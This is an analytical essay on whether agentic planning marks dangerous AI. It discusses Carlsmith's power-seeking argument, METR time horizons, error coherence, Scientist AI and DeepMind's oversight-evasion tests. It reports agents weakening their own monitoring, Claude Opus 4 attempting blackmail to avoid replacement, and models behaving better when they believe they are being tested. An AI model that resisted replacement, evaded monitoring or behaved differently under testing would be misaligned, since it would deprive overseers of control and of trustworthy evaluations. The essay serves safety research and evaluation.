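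Real work may be much harder for AI agents than benchmark tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, extrapolated from benchmarks to estimate that the best models in September could complete 27-hour tasks 80% of the time. This was 133 times OpenAI's estimate for work inside the company, which implies that OpenAI's figure was about 12 minutes. The comparison is rough, because Naam's estimate comes from a different index of AI capability and some of the real tasks may have been impossible. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that an agent can carry out a plan in a company or a government as reliably as in a test.

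### Do errors become more coherent?

Time horizons show how often agents succeed, but the argument about power also depends on how they fail. A system that consistently pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in the same way each time, while one that loses track of what it is doing should go wrong in different ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure the difference. They usually gave a model each task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

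error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error.

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results differ from that average.

Suppose two coding agents, A and B, try to fix the same bug many times, and four tests check each attempt. Both agents pass three of the four on every attempt, but A always fails the last test, while B fails one at random. If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, averaging the squared errors over the four tests gives these results.

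| Agent | Average score on the four tests | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3/4, 3/4, 3/4, 3/4 | 1/16 | 3/16 | 3/4 |

The agents have the same total error, but all of A's error is consistent and most of B's is not.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Even when a model attempted the same task repeatedly, its errors were more incoherent in the longer attempts than in the shorter ones, although both scored about equally well, so task difficulty does not fully explain the pattern.

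Capability had a mixed effect on coherence. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models' errors were more coherent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, the larger models' errors were at least as incoherent, though the data were noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Larger models got closer to the lowest point, and their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it coherently over many steps. They predict that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but will be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

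One problem with this prediction is that error-incoherence measures the share of a model's error that comes from variance, not the amount of variance. If a larger model reduces bias² from 4 to 1 and variance from 4 to 2, its error-incoherence rises from 50% to 67%, although its behaviour has become less erratic. A model that fails once in a thousand attempts could have completely incoherent errors and still carry out almost every plan. The results are therefore compatible with METR's finding that models complete increasingly long tasks.

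Consistent errors don't have to come from a wrong goal. Agent A may always fail the last test because it doesn't know some fact about the program. And a planner with a fixed goal may vary its methods, as an embezzler might use a different bank account each time. If researchers recorded only the account numbers, the embezzler's behaviour would look random.

The study's tasks also had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that training on them rewarded what people wanted. They worry that where training rewards the wrong thing, the resulting bias would come to dominate as models improve. Carlsmith's argument is about training that rewards the wrong thing, so the prediction about accidents may not apply to it. The study is better evidence against the assumption that coherence comes automatically with intelligence.

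Some of the incoherence is also fixable. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each question, the variance of the averaged answer fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. An agent usually can't take a real action 32 times and average the results, but it could compare 32 draft plans before acting on one.

### Three systems compared

The ratings below are rough judgements about typical systems. The coding agent is one built on a leading language model of 2026.

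| Dimension | Chess engine | Self-driving car | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of horizon | Many moves, but never beyond the game | Seconds for steering, up to hours for the route | Probably to the end of the task; unclear beyond that |
| Breadth of world model | The board | Roads, traffic and people nearby | Software, computers and much general knowledge, including some about itself |
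| Range of options | All legal moves | Routes and manoeuvres | Almost anything that commands on its computer can do |
| Flexibility | Very high within the rules of chess | High in ordinary traffic, lower in strange situations | High when software fails, uneven elsewhere |
| Share of behaviour driven by planning | Nearly all | Moderate, since some driving is closer to reflex | Unclear |
| Coherence over time | Very high during a game | High during a trip | Good during most tasks, often low between tasks |
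| Scale of objective | One game | One trip | Usually one task |

The chess engine is the purest planner of the three and the least able to seek power. It scores higher than the coding agent on flexibility within its domain, coherence and the share of its behaviour that planning drives, but none of its options involves anything outside the board. The coding agent's options can include interfering with the people who supervise it, as OpenAI's agents showed when they weakened their own monitoring. Adding up the scores on all seven dimensions could therefore easily rank these two systems in the wrong order.

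### Is there a defensible threshold?

A system can score so low on certain dimensions that the argument no longer applies to it. If a planner's world model doesn't include anything that would give it power, a longer horizon or greater flexibility will not lead it to seek power. It also won't seek power if it never considers an option that would provide it, or if it looks only one step ahead and power would be useful only later. These are defensible thresholds for excluding a system, at least as long as nobody gives it a broader model or more options.

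It is much harder to choose a score above which a system is dangerous, because the score that matters on one dimension depends on the others and on the system's surroundings. The agent that needed five days to get a second computer had a reason to do so only if it looked more than ten days ahead. In general, if getting a resource takes c days and then makes work k times faster, the agent benefits only if

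H > kc/(k − 1).

If someone leaves a second computer unlocked, so that getting it takes an hour instead of five days, the agent needs to look only a little more than two hours ahead. A rule that treats every planning horizon under ten days as safe would then be wrong, even though the agent has not changed.

Casper and colleagues needed a cut-off for their index, so they left out systems that were not meaningfully more agentic than ChatGPT-4o, judged by the four properties together. The cut-off kept the list to 67 systems and is reasonable for a database, but it isn't evidence that danger begins just above ChatGPT-4o. Rules that use such scales face a similar difficulty.

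Rating AI systems one at a time can also miss a dangerous combination. In a group of specialised systems, one might have a broad world model, another might propose plans and a third might carry them out for weeks. Each system could fall below a sensible threshold on some dimension while the group exceeded the thresholds on all of them, so the ratings should cover the whole group and any computers, money and people it has access to.

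## Dangerous systems that do not plan, and planners that are not dangerous

People who treat agentic planning as a sign of danger may mean that every dangerous AI system plans. They may mean that Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking applies to planners that are also capable and strategically aware. Or they may mean only that planners are the best place to start looking for danger. A counterexample to one of these claims doesn't necessarily refute the others. Carlsmith doesn't claim that every dangerous AI system plans, and he describes his argument as one of many versions of the worry about AI.

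### When a person supplies the plan

In one experiment, researchers took an AI model for discovering drugs and rewarded it for toxicity instead of medical benefit. Within six hours it had produced 40,000 potentially toxic molecules, some deadlier than known chemical weapons. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites this in its discussion of misuse, where an AI system may work exactly as intended and the danger comes from what a person wants to do with it. The model had no preference about whether anyone was poisoned, and anyone who wanted to use the molecules as a weapon would have had to do the planning themselves.

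The same division of labour could cause a much larger catastrophe. Suppose an intelligence agency has an AI system that can break into almost any computer, but officers choose the targets, decide when to hide and respond when the victims fight back. If the officers use the system to take over a country, its citizens lose as much power as they would to an AI with plans of its own. This could also happen sooner than a takeover by an APS system, because the agency's system needs fewer abilities.

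Carlsmith worries less about AI systems that don't seek power, because they won't resist attempts to stop them and their harm is therefore easier to contain. That reasoning doesn't apply here, because the officers would resist. The case is a clear counterexample to the claim that every dangerous AI system plans. It doesn't affect the argument about power-seeking AI, since here people are seeking the power.

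Relying on human planners limits what the agency can do. If each copy of the system needs a decision every 30 minutes, and each decision takes an officer three minutes, one officer can direct ten copies. A thousand copies would need a hundred officers, any of whom might refuse an order or talk to a journalist. The agency could avoid this by letting the system choose its own targets and timing, but then the system would be planning how to achieve an objective the agency had given it.

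An advisor whose plans other people carry out is harder to classify. Suppose a mayor asks an AI system how to reduce reported crime, and it recommends replacing the telephone line for reporting crimes with a long form. The police adopt the form and the figures fall. If the system recommended the form because it predicted this result, it was planning by Carlsmith's definition, which can include systems that only answer questions. But the system may just have learned which recommendations mayors approve of. In that case, nobody may have foreseen the harm, because the system made no prediction and the mayor trusted it.

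The mayor's approval is a safeguard only if the mayor would reject a bad plan. Carlsmith similarly argues that if people who perform one step of an automated process don't meaningfully constrain what the whole process does, it may not matter whether they or an AI perform that step. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) suggests that politicians may increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the law is. Politicians who couldn't evaluate the answers without consulting another AI system would still hold office but have little influence over the result.

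### Copies that spread without a plan

Carlsmith concedes that pathogens and computer viruses are a closer analogy to power-seeking AI than nuclear contamination is, because they replicate themselves. A computer virus can spread quickly without representing where its spread will lead. If every infected computer infects one more each day, a single infection becomes about a billion in 30 days (2³⁰ ≈ 1.07 billion), as long as there are enough vulnerable computers.

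Processes like this can get past safety tests. Carlsmith recounts an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to limit how fast some simulated organisms reproduced. After each mutation, Ofria's program measured how fast the mutant reproduced in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop reproducing there. Ofria then randomised the test's inputs to make the test harder to recognise. The organisms evolved to use their faster methods only some of the time, so some of them passed the test and reproduced faster afterwards. The program produced this apparent deception by deleting the organisms that behaved differently, without any organism predicting that it would be deleted.

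Unlike planners, such processes can't prepare for something new. Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people but couldn't anticipate the vaccination campaign that eradicated it. Pathogens and viruses show that a process can be extremely dangerous without planning, but planning may still add to the danger.

### Planning by parts that do not plan

The four programs in Carlsmith's automated company can plan together, although none of them plans by itself. For example, the company could adopt the plan with the highest predicted earnings among those that human judges are at least 80% likely to approve.

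| Plan | Predicted earnings | Chance that judges approve |
|---|---|---|
| Open a new factory | $10 million | 95% |
| Raise prices | $14 million | 90% |
| Buy the firm that audits the company | $20 million | 85% |
| Bribe officials | $30 million | 1% |

The company will buy its auditor, which gives it power over an organisation that is supposed to oversee it, although none of the four programs has any preference about auditors. The plan passes because the program that checks it predicts only what the judges would say, and the judges may not realise why buying the auditor is so profitable.

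The company as a whole is a planner by Carlsmith's definition, so it is a counterexample only if each program is assessed separately. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers underestimate the risks of AI agents because they concentrate on the abilities of individual models. It defines a system as having "functional agency" if the system generates actions towards an objective, represents how actions lead to outcomes, and adapts when those relationships change. In the company, one program generates plans and another predicts their earnings. If the predictor learns that factories have become unprofitable, the company adapts. The company therefore meets all three conditions, though no single program does.

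The designers of Carlsmith's company meant it to plan, but he thinks separate systems could also interact in ways nobody anticipated and begin to behave like an agent. This behavior would be harder to catch, because nobody would have a reason to test the combination.

### Losing influence when nobody seeks it

AI might also leave people without power even if no person or AI system tries to bring this about. *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes one way this could happen. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly, such as reducing reported crime, and badly for goals like preventing crime. In this scenario, AI widens the gap. Companies and governments get better at improving the measured numbers, which gradually stop reflecting what people wanted. People correct the measures for a while, until the system becomes too complicated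 for them to understand.

Some of the systems in this story may plan. In one of Christiano's examples, somebody wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice. They could try many messages and keep the ones that work, or build a model that predicts Bob's behaviour and use it to search for actions that would win his vote. Only the second method is planning by Carlsmith's definition, but neither involves an AI system that seeks power for itself. Christiano later describes systems that do seek influence, and behave well until they no longer need people's cooperation. That part of his essay is close to Carlsmith's argument, so it isn't a counterexample.

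*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by AI researcher Andrew Critch, considers processes that continue no matter which agents carry out each step. For example, if one of a group of friends walking to a restaurant wanders off, the others keep going, and it doesn't matter much who is in front. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, suggests explaining the outcomes of such processes by roles and market structure rather than by what particular companies do.

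In Critch's main story, companies adopt software that automates management, and those that automate less fall behind. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with each other, too quickly for regulators to follow. They also sell people plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to argue that they are doing harm. Eventually they use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't. The story ends the same way in two other versions, one where engineers lose their jobs before managers do and one where banks automate instead of being left behind.

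The software in that story can plan, but software that only follows an if-then rule could also cause a catastrophe. For example, two countries might each set up a system that detects attacks and automatically retaliates with everything it has. If one system malfunctioned, it could start a war that kills everyone. The same could happen if the systems only warned human officers who had orders to retaliate.

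Kulveit and colleagues explain how people could lose influence. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because economies and governments need their work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of economic output and payments for labour are about 60%. If AI systems do most of the work, people will earn less and companies will have less reason to make what people want. People could ask the state to redistribute the companies' profits, but they would then depend on a state that no longer needed their work or taxes. All this could happen while every AI system did what its owner asked, and Kulveit and colleagues say it needs no "deliberate or even agentic action by AIs". *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise describes gradual loss of control as a risk that does not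 come from a single agent or defining event.

How serious this is depends on how much it costs a company to keep people in charge. Suppose the economy grows by a factor of G, while companies that keep people in charge grow at a fraction f of the average rate. Their share of the economy is then multiplied by

G^(f − 1).

By the time the economy has grown ten-thousandfold, their share will have fallen by about 31% if f = 0.96, or by 99% if f = 0.5. Kulveit and colleagues expect human oversight to be a significant disadvantage because AI systems will make better and faster decisions. But nobody has measured f for an economy like the one they describe.

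Carlsmith disagrees with Critch about which problem matters more. He would feel substantially better about the situation if people could reliably make each AI system do what its designers intended. For example, a mayor could ask a trustworthy AI adviser whether the city was losing control of its police and get an honest answer. Kulveit and colleagues think this would not be enough, because those who resist the pressure to automate will lose out to those who don't. Their argument is strongest where rivals can't make a binding agreement. If rivals can make one, honest advisers might help them reach it in time.

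*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. Progress could be interrupted if, for example, AI companies ran short of money for research because their customers had lost their incomes. The scenarios are still plausible enough to count against the claim that danger requires a system with a plan to gain power. They are weaker evidence that danger doesn't require planning at all, because many of the systems in them would probably plan.

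### Counting people and machines as one system

Counting the people around an AI as part of the system is one way to defend the claim that every dangerous system plans. The officers and their hacking system make and execute plans together, and so do the mayor, the AI adviser and the police. On this view, it was a mistake to examine the AI alone.

We then learn very little about AI from the claim. A burglar with a crowbar also makes and executes plans, but calling the pair an agentic planner would teach us nothing about crowbars. Carlsmith avoids this problem by counting nations and companies as human agents if people are a central part of them. An arrangement in which people do only some of the work is harder to classify. His remark about people who don't meaningfully constrain a process suggests testing whether the arrangement would make different decisions if a program that approves everything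 replaced the human reviewers. If it wouldn't, the people weren't acting as a check, and it makes sense to treat the arrangement as an AI system.

Counting everything as one system also makes it harder to see how to prevent the harm. Police could stop the intelligence agency by arresting its officers, but this wouldn't stop a hacking system with its own plans. Retraining the system might fix its objectives but wouldn't change what the officers want.

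This approach works worst for competition between companies. Suppose everyone learns that current methods will cause production to collapse in 20 years. A single planner that wanted production to last would change its methods. Competing companies might not, because any company that changed alone would lose its customers now and still suffer from the collapse later. The economy therefore fails a version of the revaluation test, even if every company in it would pass. In this respect competition is like natural selection. Critch decided not to call such processes agents because he thought the term would confuse more than it helped.

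### Narrow planners and modest ones

AlphaZero plans its moves but is harmless, because it has no strategic awareness and winning at Go confers little power. A program that used a map of a computer network to plan break-ins could do enormous damage. But if its model didn't include the computer it runs on or the people who might switch it off, it would not plan to stop them. A system can therefore have advanced capability and agentic planning, and be very destructive, without seeking power.

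A planner with strategic awareness is not necessarily a serious threat, because it may lack the skills its plans require. Carlsmith gives the example of a great hacker but poor writer who tries to gain power through journalism. He also suggests that developers could build systems that are excellent at one kind of science but bad at hacking, persuasion and military strategy. Such a system would be about as useful for curing cancer as one that also had those skills, and probably much less dangerous. But a system that is good only at biology might still design a deadly virus.

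A planner with a short horizon has less to gain from power, and Carlsmith adds that it is more likely to give up power after using it. However, a very capable system that cares only about the next hour could do a lot of harm in that time. It might also find a way to make the hour last longer, for example by stopping its internal clock. People with long-term goals could also have short-sighted systems write and carry out a long plan one piece at a time, and the arrangement as a whole would then have a long horizon.

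Developers could also aim for modest objectives, which give little value to extra resources or penalise large effects on the world. A system with such an objective might plan constantly but have almost no use for power. However, it is hard to ensure that training produces the intended objective. A system penalised for large effects might learn to avoid only those its trainers notice.

### The grid system

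Carlsmith's example of an electrical grid system is the most direct challenge to his argument. The system has advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness, and its bad objective leaves one town without electricity during certain storms, but it doesn't seek power.

Such a system might never consider plans that involve seeking power, or it might consider them and score them very low. Suppose the system gives sending all the electricity to town A a score of 10. Locking out the engineers first, so that they can't restore town B's supply, would raise the score to 15. One version of the system never considers the lockout. Another considers it but subtracts 20 for taking control away from people, which leaves −5. Both versions send the electricity to town A without locking out the engineers.

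If somebody mentions that locking the engineers out is possible, the first version may compare 15 with 10 and do it, while the second still won't. A new ability could have the same effect. Carlsmith points out that a person who learns to hack into bank accounts becomes more likely to consider plans that involve doing so. But he also thinks the two versions may be hard to tell apart, because a strong tendency to rule out certain plans could be part of what a system values.

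The grid system is dangerous in the ordinary sense, since people in town B could die without heating. But it can do only as much harm as its control of the grid allows, and it won't resist when the engineers intervene. Carlsmith's prediction is about what to expect "in general and by default", so one hypothetical exception doesn't refute it. The prediction would be seriously weakened if ordinary training usually produced systems like this one.

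### Why people rarely seize power

People are the most familiar planners, and few of them try to rule the world. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Carlsmith quotes, says there is no law that intelligent agents must become ruthless conquerors, and he gives women as a counterexample.

Carlsmith replies, as he does with the billion-dollar cheque, that most people's circumstances give them little reason to seek power. They are roughly as capable as their peers, face legal and social penalties, and often object to harming others.

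To show how these limits work, Carlsmith imagines hiring a contractor called Bob who wants money only for himself. This is usually safe, because Carlsmith would pay Bob for his work and keep him away from the company's bank account, and Bob would know that he might go to prison for stealing. But if Bob could hack into the account without anyone finding out, his selfishness would matter much more. People are therefore good evidence that planners can live together safely when they can keep each other in check, but weaker evidence about planners that are far more capable than everyone around them.

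### Which claims survive

The cases affect the three claims differently.

| Case | Every dangerous AI system plans | Capable, strategically aware planners tend to seek power | Look at planners first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system that a person directs step by step | Defeated | Unaffected | Weaker if misuse comes sooner |
| Self-replicating virus | Defeated, if it counts as AI | Unaffected | Slightly weaker |
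| Advisor that doesn't predict results | Defeated, if people follow bad advice | Unaffected | Slightly weaker |
| Automated company | Unaffected, if the company is the unit | Unaffected | Unaffected, if inspectors test the whole company |
| Automatic retaliation | Defeated | Unaffected | Weaker |
| Competition between companies | Weaker, though many of the systems may plan | Unaffected | Weaker |
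| AlphaZero | Unaffected | Unaffected; it lacks strategic awareness | Weaker; inspectors would waste time on it |
| Planner with a short horizon or modest objective | Unaffected | Narrower; the objective matters too | Slightly weaker |
| Grid system that never considers power | Unaffected | Weaker if such systems are easy to train | Unaffected |
| People | Unaffected | Narrower; circumstances matter too | Unaffected |

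The claim that every dangerous AI system plans is false, since one clear counterexample refutes it. The claim about power-seeking is much harder to refute because it doesn't cover systems that don't plan. The main challenge to it comes from planners that have the right abilities but don't seek power, and even if these cases don't refute it, it could still be false.

The advice to look at planners first is harder to assess. Planners may not be the first AI systems to cause a catastrophe, since people could cause one by misusing a less capable system. But planners may be the hardest to deal with once something has gone wrong, because they can anticipate attempts to stop them. Grey and Segerie think agency makes other abilities more dangerous but isn't risky in itself. An agent that can deceive people could manipulate them over a long period, and one that can recognise a test could behave well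 only during tests. This suggests looking first for systems with dangerous abilities and then checking which of them plan. An inspector with little time would then avoid starting with chess engines, which plan but aren't dangerous.

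## Using the criterion in design, testing and rules

If planning gives a capable AI system its reason to seek power, the obvious precaution is to build useful systems that do not plan. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early case for this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of an organisation that worked on the dangers of superintelligent AI.

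### Tools and agents

Karnofsky compared two kinds of program that both calculate which action would do best by some measure. A "tool" then explains the calculation to a person, while an "agent" carries out the action. Google Maps is a tool. It scores several routes, displays the best one and lets the driver choose another, and it has no reason to trick anyone into taking its suggestion. Karnofsky expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default, because programmers can usually separate the calculation from what the program does with the result.

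The blog post *Tools versus agents* describes a hypothetical AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases. A tool would show both to a person, who would reject the first. This safeguard works well when a plan is obviously bad, but less well when the plan is complicated and the summary leaves out its main drawback.

The writer Gwern Branwen replied in 2016, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that agents would outcompete tools for two reasons. The first is speed. Suppose a person's approval takes up a share h of the time needed for each decision, and AI makes the rest s times faster. The whole process then becomes faster by a factor of

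1 / (h + (1 − h)/s),

which can never exceed 1/h. If approval takes half the time, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed. A trading firm that kept a person in this position would lose to one that didn't. People can also make the results worse. In chess tournaments where humans played with the help of programs, the humans at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, according to Branwen, games increasingly turned on human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

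Branwen's second reason is that agents learn and reason better. They can choose which examples to study, how long to think about a problem and which experiment to run next. An agent can also behave like a tool by declining to act, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool.

The argument about speed has held up, since the leading companies now concentrate on agents. The second argument defines action very broadly. A neural network that uses more computation on one corner of a picture is "acting" in Branwen's sense, but it has no reason to seek power, because its choice concerns nothing outside the picture. The comparison between the best agent and the best tool also leaves out safety. A slightly worse tool could be the better choice if the agent might cause a catastrophe, though a company has less reason to choose it if other people would bear most of the harm.

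### Carlsmith's three reasons to expect planners

Carlsmith gives three reasons why developers might build strategically aware planners despite the risks, and he finds their usefulness the strongest. Planning is a general way to get results in an unfamiliar environment that allows little trial and error. For example, a company can't launch a product a thousand times to learn what works. Even a system that only answers questions may do better if it plans what data to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow. Carlsmith writes that he would take substantial comfort from learning that other systems could do these jobs equally well.

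The second reason is that, with current techniques, training a planner may be the cheapest way to automate a task even if the task doesn't require planning. Many useful tasks come with little training data, so developers might do best to train a general system that understands the world and plans well, then adapt it to each task. Current methods also make it hard to keep a system ignorant of its own situation, because it learns from enormous amounts of internet text.

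Third, planning might appear as a by-product of training. A system trained only to predict text could learn to make and execute plans because this improved its predictions, and its developer might not notice.

Carlsmith counts all three reasons as "incentives", and explains this with an analogy. If people want tables and the cheapest wood is flammable, there is an incentive to make flammable tables even though nobody wants a table that burns. Better techniques would remove the second reason, as cheap fire-resistant wood would for tables. They would not help with the first, because in that case customers want the dangerous property itself. For example, an assistant that can run a business for a month is valuable because it plans.

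### Scientist AI

The most developed attempt to provide the safer material is Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025. They suggested using it to help human scientists, check the actions of AI agents, and help researchers build more intelligent systems safely. That June, Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal to develop Scientist AI. LawZero describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the ways a system can affect the world. Scientist AI is supposed to have as much intelligence as possible but very little goal-directedness and few affordances. In Carlsmith's terms, it would have the world model but not the objectives or the execution.

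*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design in detail. Its core is a Predictor, which receives a question and returns a probability. The Predictor learns from text that another program has rewritten to separate facts from claims. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that calls its product safe. The rewritten record states only that the company said so on a certain date. To explain the record, the Predictor has to consider whether the product is safe or the company would have said this anyway.

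Suppose 70% of similar products are safe, and that companies call 95% of the safe ones and 60% of the unsafe ones safe. The probability that this product is safe is then

(0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.79.

The company's statement raises the probability that the product is safe only from 70% to 79%, whereas a model that imitates company statements would repeat that the product is safe. Similarly, when a person writes that they want to survive or get rich, the Predictor should learn this as a fact about that person, without adopting the goal.

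Bengio and colleagues call the second safeguard consequence-invariant training. Developers train the Predictor on a fixed set of data and never reward it for what happens after someone uses its answers. They also must not choose between versions of the Predictor by checking which one was more accurate after release.

A bank run shows why such a strict rule might be necessary. A bank might have a 5% chance of failing if a trusted AI publishes a low estimate of the risk, but a 99% chance if it publishes a high one, because customers would rush to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 5% and 99% would both be correct once published, but the second would be more accurate on average, because a bank that is almost certain to fail is easier to predict. A developer who kept the version with the best record after release would therefore select for a system that causes bank runs, although nobody had given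 it that goal. Under the 2025 proposal, the AI would avoid this problem by predicting what would happen in an imagined world where it didn't exist or had no influence. The 2026 design lets the Predictor estimate the effect of each possible forecast, and leaves the choice between them to separate code with written criteria.

That code also contains a guardrail. Before an AI agent installs a software patch, for example, the Predictor estimates the probability of harm if the agent goes ahead, p, and if it doesn't, p₀. The guardrail blocks the patch if

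log(p/(1 − p)) − log(p₀/(1 − p₀)) > α,

where α is a threshold that people have set. If the patch would raise the probability of harm from 0.1% to 1%, the left-hand side is about 2.3. The guardrail would block the patch with α = 1 and allow it with α = 3.

### Does the design remove planning or move it?

The guardrail chooses between actions by their predicted results, so the Predictor and the surrounding code may together count as a planner in Carlsmith's sense, much like the automated company. The 2025 paper argues that scientists could design good experiments from probabilities alone, without training an agent to do research. A program could calculate how much each experiment would be expected to reveal and recommend the best one. That program may also count as a planner, because it would use a model of the world to choose actions for their results.

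The design still has an advantage over an ordinary AI agent, whose objectives lie somewhere in billions of numbers that nobody can read. Here, people would write the objectives in code that an auditor can inspect, and could limit them to one experiment or one patch. "Non-agentic" therefore describes the Predictor well but could mislead when applied to a product that contains it. Somebody could also ask the Predictor which plan would be most likely to bring down a government, then carry out that plan. The 2026 paper's guarantees don't cover misuse or the safety of agents that other people build around the Predictor.

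### The safety argument and its gaps

Training might produce a planner inside the Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues reply with a bound on how likely this is to be dangerous. They first group all the possible Predictors by how well they fit the training objective. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and let C be the largest factor by which training could increase that share. Then

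P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The authors expect R to be tiny because a Predictor could cause a serious catastrophe only by underestimating the danger of many separate steps in a coordinated way. They expect C to be modest because training doesn't reward a Predictor for the effects of its answers.

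The inequality holds under its assumptions, but nobody has measured either number for a real system. The expectation about R is also more convincing when errors are independent than when they share a cause. If a harmful plan has to pass 20 checks, and each independently misses the danger a tenth of the time, the probability that the plan passes them all is 10⁻²⁰. But if all 20 checks depend on one fact missing from the training data, they could all miss the danger together. The paper acknowledges that its theorems do not show whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards.

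It also concedes that the Predictor might hold beliefs it can't put into words. A separate component, the Explainer, has to state the claims an answer depends on, and the Predictor assigns a probability to each. This should expose a scheme that the system can express in language, but not necessarily one that exists only in its internal activity.

Funding for Scientist AI has grown faster than the public evidence that it works. LawZero began with $40 million from philanthropists. In July 2026, the chip company NVIDIA donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) plans to use to train and evaluate core components. In September, LawZero (2026) announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany. But the July paper doesn't provide a finished algorithm for the program that separates facts from claims, only a list of requirements. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in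 check?*, published in November, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The first is meant to be a guardrail, and The Logic reports that the immediate aim is to attach it to other companies' models. A successful guardrail would make planners safer to use, but it wouldn't show that the economy doesn't need them.

### How developers test for dangerous planning

Since developers are building planners anyway, they need to know which ones are dangerous. The AI Agent Index and METR's time horizons describe how independently agents work and how difficult their tasks are. Google DeepMind has tried to test more directly for reasoning that could lead to a loss of control. In February 2025, it announced that it would look for a "baseline instrumental reasoning ability", meaning enough skill at finding useful means to an end for a model to undermine human control (Google DeepMind,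 2025).

Google's safety framework defined two levels. A model reaches the first if it has enough situational awareness and ability to evade basic oversight that, without further safeguards, Google can't rule out the model seriously undermining human control. It reaches the second if Google can't rule this out even while monitoring the model's written reasoning. The Decoder reports that Google planned to respond to the first level with automated monitoring of that reasoning and was still researching a response to the second.

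In 2025, Mary Phuong and co-authors at Google DeepMind published 16 tests of these abilities. Eleven test whether a model can reason about itself and its deployment and use what it learns, and five test whether it can get around oversight. They argued that a model that fails these tests is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by secretly working against its developers. None of the models they tested showed a worrying level of either ability, but models have since become much more capable.

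Google has also changed how it uses such tests. Version 3.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, called the misalignment levels exploratory and gave no criteria for accepting the risk of a model that reached one. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, includes a level for stealth and situational awareness and sets criteria. It treats the risk from a model below every level as acceptable because the model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to a serious accident or attack. The risk from a model that reaches the stealth level can still be acceptable if its safeguards are good enough or if it is very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies. Google also requires adequate security for the model's weights.

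These two grounds for accepting a model require different evidence. To show that a model can't evade oversight, developers have to test the full extent of its abilities, so Google gives models extra software and computing time. Evidence that it wouldn't evade oversight has to come from watching what it does when it has a reason and an opportunity. The difference corresponds to Carlsmith's distinction between the ability to plan and planning-driven behaviour. As models improve, fewer will be safe because they can't evade oversight, and developers will have to rely more on evidence about how models behave when they can.

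Some of that evidence appears in system cards, the reports that developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks. In May 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 described a test set in a fictional company, where emails revealed that an engineer was about to replace the model and was having an affair. The testers left the model few options besides accepting replacement or blackmailing the engineer. It attempted blackmail in 84% of trials even when the emails stated that its replacement shared its values, and more often when they implied that the replacement did not.

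That comparison resembles a revaluation test because it changes the consequences of replacement. The increase suggests that the model took account of the consequences for its values. But if only those consequences had mattered, the model should have been far less likely to resist a replacement that shared its values. The 84% figure might reflect a goal of continuing to operate, or the model might have been continuing a story in which blackmail seemed the natural next step. Testers could learn more by changing other outcomes, for example by making it clear that blackmail would fail.

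### What a pass shows

A good test result is harder to interpret than a bad one, partly because a limited number of tests can miss rare misbehaviour. If a model behaves well in n independent tests, we can be 95% confident only that its rate of misbehaviour is below about 3/n. After 300 clean tests, the rate could still be as high as 1%. A model that misbehaves in one situation in a thousand would pass all 300 tests about 74% of the time, and could then misbehave a thousand times in a million uses.

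Even this calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. In a follow-up study in June 2025, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the blackmail scenario was real. It attempted blackmail 55% of the time when it stated the scenario was real and 6.5% when it stated it was a test. If a model can recognise tests, passing them may therefore show only how it behaves when it thinks it is being tested.

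Changing the model's internal activity may not solve this problem, because models can sometimes notice the change. Fornasiere, Bronzi and other researchers at LawZero hid parts of language models' activations or added random noise to them while the models processed a particular sentence. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could identify the disturbed sentence, often with perfect accuracy. The study doesn't show that models would use this ability to behave better during tests, but testers can't assume that their interference goes unnoticed.

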